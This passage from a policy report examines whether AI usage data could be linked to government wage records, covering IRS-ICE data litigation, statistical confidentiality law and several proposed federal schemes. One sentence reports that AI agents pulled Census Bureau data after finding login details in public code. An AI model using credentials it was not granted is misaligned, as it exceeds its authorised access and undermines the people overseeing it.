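2. The IRS compared the file with its own records and disclosed 47,289 addresses. It found about 90 percent of these people by name and taxpayer number.
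3. For those people, the IRS did not check whether ICE had supplied a real address, as the law requires. Some entries read "Unknown Address".
4. A single ICE employee received the results, although the law limits disclosure to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation or proceeding.

In November 2025, a federal judge blocked the IRS from sharing more taxpayer data with ICE, but the IRS had already sent the addresses. In February 2026, a Massachusetts judge barred ICE from using them, finding that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping criminal and civil enforcement separate, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The government appealed both orders. An appeals court upheld the November order in September 2026, ruling that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code, as FedScoop's *Appeals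 court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports.

The case shows that agencies can match people on a huge scale before a court intervenes, and that a court can't undo the disclosure of an address to ICE. It doesn't show that officials would ignore CIPSEA. The tax code has an exception for criminal investigations, and the same appeals court had ruled in February that the agreement was probably lawful. CIPSEA has no such exception, so officials would have a much weaker argument for using statistical records. Community groups in the Massachusetts case argued that the sharing discouraged immigrants from complying with tax law. AI users who feared something similar might refuse to take part in research, or stop using the service.

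The federal government is also seeking more access to state records. In August 2025 the Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation (UC) Program; Data Availability* (2025) proposed requiring states to give federal officials confidential unemployment insurance data for oversight and audits. Under the old rules, this sharing was optional. The department tied the proposal to a presidential order against "information silos". According to PolicyRisk's *Labor Department Validates Unemployment Benefit Data Collection*, the final rule takes effect on 16 November 2026, and states have until 16 September 2027 to change their laws.

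The rule is aimed at benefit fraud, but federal auditors might be able to use it to demand the linked file if a state wage office matched the developer's list and stored the result with its unemployment records. The matching should therefore take place at a federal statistical agency, where Title 13 or CIPSEA would protect the linked file. Those laws would not protect the state's original wage records or the developer's original logs.

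Even the Census Bureau's protections depend on people in government upholding them. In July 2026 the Bureau changed the charter of the committee that oversees its confidentiality policies, adding political appointees and removing a requirement to reject political influence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Ex-Staffers Question Census Bureau Independence After Political Changes to Key Oversight Committee*. The Bureau has also proposed collecting data on people's legal status, which CREW, a watchdog group, opposes. Neither step lets immigration officers see individual records, but Congress could allow it by suspending census confidentiality, as it did during the war in 1942. The Bureau then gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

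Officials who misuse statistical records face prison, and a 2024 Office of Management and Budget regulation, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*, restates agencies' duty to use such data only for statistics. These are serious deterrents, but they work only if someone discovers the misuse and prosecutors act. Advance notice would help. In the tax case, the judge required the IRS to notify the court before making further disclosures. A linkage agreement could similarly require the agency to tell an outside board about any request for individual records and wait long enough for a court to consider it.

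The best safeguard is not to create a permanent linked file. The encrypted methods that Estonia and Boston used can produce totals without putting everyone's records in one place. A study that follows people for years needs a file, but the agency can store names separately and, once it has checked the matches, delete the table that links email addresses to Social Security numbers. That table is more dangerous than any single study because officials could use it to match AI accounts to almost any other government file.

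Deleting the bridge, the file linking AI accounts to Social Security numbers, would also keep outsiders from getting it. Castillo writes that in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had pulled Census Bureau data, reportedly after finding login details in public code. Although the Commerce Department replied that those data were already public, the bridge file would not be.

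## Would the schemes now proposed make linkage possible?

The main American schemes proposed by December 2026 would let analysts compare AI use with jobs and pay in the same area, age group or occupation. None clearly provides for matching individual users to their wage records. The Labor Department has signed data-sharing agreements with several large technology companies but appears to have published nothing from them yet.

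Two of the schemes are U.S. Senate bills. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* would create a public database of AI use, and the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would combine data sharing with new labour statistics. The Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub is already under way. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), a joint paper from the Foundation for American Innovation and the research organisation GovAI, proposes what the Hub should collect. The last scheme comes from a task force set up by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank.

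| Scheme | Data on AI use | Protection | What analysts could join it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce Transparency Act | Totals by broad task, place, age range and period | No figures about a person or attributed to a company | Job and wage tables by place, age and quarter |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | "Anonymized" data, with published statistics by occupation | Statistical use only, with legal confidentiality | Job tables by occupation |
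| AI Workforce Hub | Whatever partner companies agree to share | Depends on each agreement | Payroll, hiring and spending data from other partners |
| Foundation for American Innovation and GovAI | Anonymised usage statistics from leading developers | A secure home within the Hub | Employment, earnings and hiring by occupation |
| SCSP and NVIDIA | Business data on AI adoption | A statistical agency would run it | Government, state and education data |

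### The Workforce Transparency Act

Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the bill on 30 April 2026. Under it, a developer could choose to give the Labor Department totals showing how its users' interactions divide among broad activities, such as writing, coding, analysis and translation. The developer could break these down by state or metropolitan area, by adult age range and over time.

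For Anchorage, the totals might show that 12 percent of local AI use in a quarter was "analysis". They wouldn't show how much of it came from accountants, because the bill doesn't list occupation among the breakdowns. A student's statistics homework would also count as "analysis". The totals might not show whether use had grown either, because the bill refers to the "distribution" of interactions, which a developer could supply as percentages.

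Government wage tables have no category for "analysis", so researchers would have to join them to AI usage records by place, age and quarter. This could still help them study entry-level hiring. For example, they could check whether software companies hired fewer people under 25 in cities where young adults used AI heavily for coding. The result would only be suggestive, since many of those young adults would be students.

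The bill rules out linking records at the level of individual people or employers. Participants may not submit anything that could reasonably be linked to an individual, and the totals they submit must not make an employer identifiable. A study of particular firms or people would need a separate arrangement.

Submitted data must be at least 91 days old. This wait would make the database a poor early warning system, but it would hardly delay a linked table, because the wage figures take even longer to appear.

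A bigger weakness is that developers could leave out much of their business use. The bill bars them from submitting anything they have promised to protect in a contract or in their own policies. Its definition of acceptable data also excludes anything a developer has defined as confidential in a contract. A developer that didn't want to report business use could therefore add a confidentiality clause to its standard contract. Business customers could submit their own totals, but few have an obvious reason to, so the database might mainly describe personal accounts.

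The Labor Department would have to combine the companies' submissions and could not attribute any figure to a particular company. This would protect commercial information, but the published figures could change whenever a company joined or left. Suppose translation makes up 10 percent of developer A's 100 million interactions and 30 percent of developer B's 300 million. If B joins a year after A, translation's published share rises from 10 to 25 percent, even if no user has changed their habits.

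The bill partly remedies this by letting a company's first submission cover the previous two years. The department could use B's older data to revise the earlier figures, although readers could then compare the old and new versions to estimate B's share. The bill offers no similar remedy if B leaves. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) describes participants as submitting data regularly, but the bill sets no schedule, so a company could submit once and stop.

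The bill also does not provide for audits. The department could sue only over a "knowing and willful misrepresentation", so it could not sue over an honest mistake like Facebook's.

OpenAI already publishes some of this information in its Signals data. The bill would add metropolitan areas, age ranges and figures from several developers in one format, but its task categories could be much coarser than OpenAI's. Its most useful provision for linkage may be a working group to improve the government's public labour statistics that combine age and occupation.

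### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

Senator Jim Banks introduced this bill in December 2025 with support from both parties. It would encourage developers and employers to share "anonymized" data on AI use at work, but it doesn't define the word. A file of individual accounts without names might qualify. But the Census Bureau would need identifiers to match those accounts to wage records, and a file that included them would no longer be anonymous, so the data would still have to be joined using shared categories.

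The categories would probably be better. The Labor Department would normally publish statistics at least every six months. The bill's example of such a statistic is the degree of AI use in various occupations. The department could skip publication if it judged that the harm to data sharing would outweigh the benefit.

The PREPARE Act would give the data stronger legal protection than the Workforce Transparency Act, which exempts submissions from freedom-of-information requests but doesn't limit them to statistical use. It would apply the confidentiality rules of CIPSEA, the federal statistics law, and forbid use of the data in regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. It would also require a description of each dataset's methods and known gaps. The bill authorises $7 million for the data-sharing programme through 2030.

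The bill would also improve the employment data that analysts need to link with AI usage records. The Census Bureau would run a pilot tracking moves between jobs for at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. It could use private payroll data, or work with states to add job titles or occupation codes to wage records. An analyst could then compare AI use among customer service representatives with how many leave that occupation and which jobs they take next.

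The pilot might never produce those figures. The first would be due 18 months after the bill became law, but it provides no extra money for them. If the Bureau decided that the work was impractical or too expensive, it could instead publish a report explaining why. The requirement would expire after four years.

Two proposals from a Senate hearing in July could do more for linkage. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center wanted employers to add occupations to wage records, and agencies to link business surveys to later hiring and pay, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The Census Bureau, which holds both kinds of data, could then compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, without using AI developers' logs.

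Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The PREPARE Act's contents could still pass as part of a larger bill, since *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* from the U.S. House has sections with nearly the same headings, including one on voluntary data sharing.

### The AI Workforce Hub

The Labor Department doesn't need a new law to accept data from volunteers. In July 2026 the department's *AI workforce hub* website listed 41 founding partners, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic was not on the list, though it supports the Workforce Transparency Act.

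The partners also include companies with employment data, such as the payroll software companies UKG and Workday and the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. Another partner is Ramp, the payments company whose records show what firms spend on AI. In principle, the Hub could match Ramp's customers to UKG's by web domain and see how employment changed after a firm bought AI. This could be much faster than waiting for wage records, but it would cover only firms that used both services, and customers' contracts might not allow it.

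How much the companies have shared is unclear. In April, FedScoop (2026) reported that an official had promised the Hub would include private data that companies had never shared before. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling later said in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, and he named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data.

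The department wants to know how businesses use AI and how they expect adoption to change. Officials could find these forecasts useful, but nobody can link a forecast to a worker's pay. A memorandum may also commit a company to very little. Until the department publishes the agreements or some results, the number of partners is weak evidence that linkage has become possible.

CIPSEA protects the data only if the department pledged to keep it confidential. Without that pledge, other officials might be able to use the data for other purposes.

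Sonderling has promised to make the findings public. He told Axios that he expects AI to assist workers and create jobs more than it eliminates them. He may be right, but someone with a public position on the question shouldn't decide which results to release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would be a better choice, especially now that the Senate has confirmed Brett Matsumoto, one of the bureau's longtime economists, as commissioner.

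### Two proposals from outside government

The Foundation for American Innovation and GovAI explicitly plan for linkage. They want the Hub to agree common standards with developers so that it can link usage statistics to data on employment, earnings and hiring in each occupation. They also propose using data from payroll and hiring companies, adding new survey questions, and setting up a committee of independent economists to analyse the results and publish regular forecasts.

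The Hub has followed part of this plan. By July it had signed up four of the six developers the paper names, all except Anthropic and xAI. It had also signed up LinkedIn and Indeed, but not the other two payroll and hiring companies named, ADP and Revelio Labs. There is no sign yet of the common standards. These matter more than the number of partners because OpenAI counts messages while Anthropic mostly counts conversations.

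The occupation figures could also be wrong if developers guessed users' jobs from their conversations, since people often ask for help with work outside their own occupation. Developers should therefore report users' stated occupations, where available, separately from any guesses.

The SCSP and NVIDIA task force went further in its final report in December 2026, recommending a partnership that the Labor Department would lead and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would operate, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). The partnership would combine government, state, business and education data on AI adoption, hiring, wages and changes at work.

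The Bureau is a sensible host because it already receives data from state wage records. But the recommendation has no confirmed government funding, and the Bureau is short of staff. The task force hopes for action within 12 to 24 months, so even if the government accepts the plan, linked figures may not appear before late 2028.

The similarity between these schemes is weaker evidence of broad agreement than it seems, because their backers overlap. SCSP's *AI & the Future of Work* page lists Senator Warner as a co-chair of the task force and Chan Park of OpenAI as a member. Park also endorsed Warner's bill on OpenAI's behalf, and SCSP and NVIDIA are partners in the Hub.

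### Should companies have to report?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the Workforce Transparency Act, according to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A voluntary system can start quickly, and companies can take part without breaking promises to their customers. However, supporting this bill commits a developer to very little, because the developer can refuse to submit anything and federal agencies may not draw an adverse inference from the refusal.

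The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing from a business research group, warns that companies that volunteer data may not represent the whole economy. Companies whose use of AI has had sensitive effects on staff may be the least willing to share. The briefing adds that response rates for the Labor Department's voluntary surveys have steadily declined. Wage records, by contrast, are nearly complete because employers have to file them.

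Missing data would be a particular problem for AI because a few companies dominate the market. If three developers account for 60, 30 and 10 percent of use and the largest stays out, the database covers only 40 percent of use. Statisticians can adjust for households missing from a survey because many similar households respond, but they can't do this for a developer with no close equivalent.

The main mandatory proposals apply to employers instead of developers:

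- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, another Warner bill, would make major companies and federal agencies report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining substantially due to AI. The Labor Department would publish quarterly reports and the underlying data.
- New York's AI Labor Information Act would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. In August its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).
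- The PREPARE Act, though otherwise mostly voluntary for companies, would make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. They would have to describe the AI and estimate the percentage of job losses it caused.

The PREPARE Act's layoff notices would be easy to link by firm, since they identify the employer. A statistical agency could look up the company in its wage records and follow the people who lost their jobs. But the notices would miss firms that hired fewer graduates without laying anyone off, and the evidence so far points most to this effect. Existing law also treats site closures separately from mass layoffs, and the bill mentions only mass layoffs, so a company that replaced an entire call centre with chatbots might not have to disclose it.

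Employers' estimates of AI's share of job losses would be unreliable too. If two companies each cut 100 jobs after a bad year in which they also introduced AI, one might attribute 10 of the losses to AI and the other might attribute 60, both in good faith. A manager might also prefer to blame AI instead of poor sales, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of a dispute with staff. Facts such as when a firm bought an AI system and how many people it employs in each occupation would be more useful than its opinion about the cause.

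A narrow legal duty on the largest developers would be better than a fully voluntary system or mandatory estimates from every employer. Each developer could report its number of active users to the Bureau of Labor Statistics every quarter under CIPSEA, broken down by state, age range and stated occupation, with personal and business accounts counted separately. Sharing more detailed data, including data on individual users, could remain voluntary and require users' consent.

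Developers would reasonably object that they need time to agree on common definitions and that business customers might worry about their own information. But OpenAI and Anthropic already produce similar statistics, so the extra work should be manageable. The Bureau could protect small groups by adding noise to the statistics, since the Commerce Department's ban on doing so doesn't apply to it.

Such a duty would be less unusual in the EU and Britain, where statistics offices can already order companies to supply some data. Neither Senate bill would give American statisticians a similar power over AI developers.
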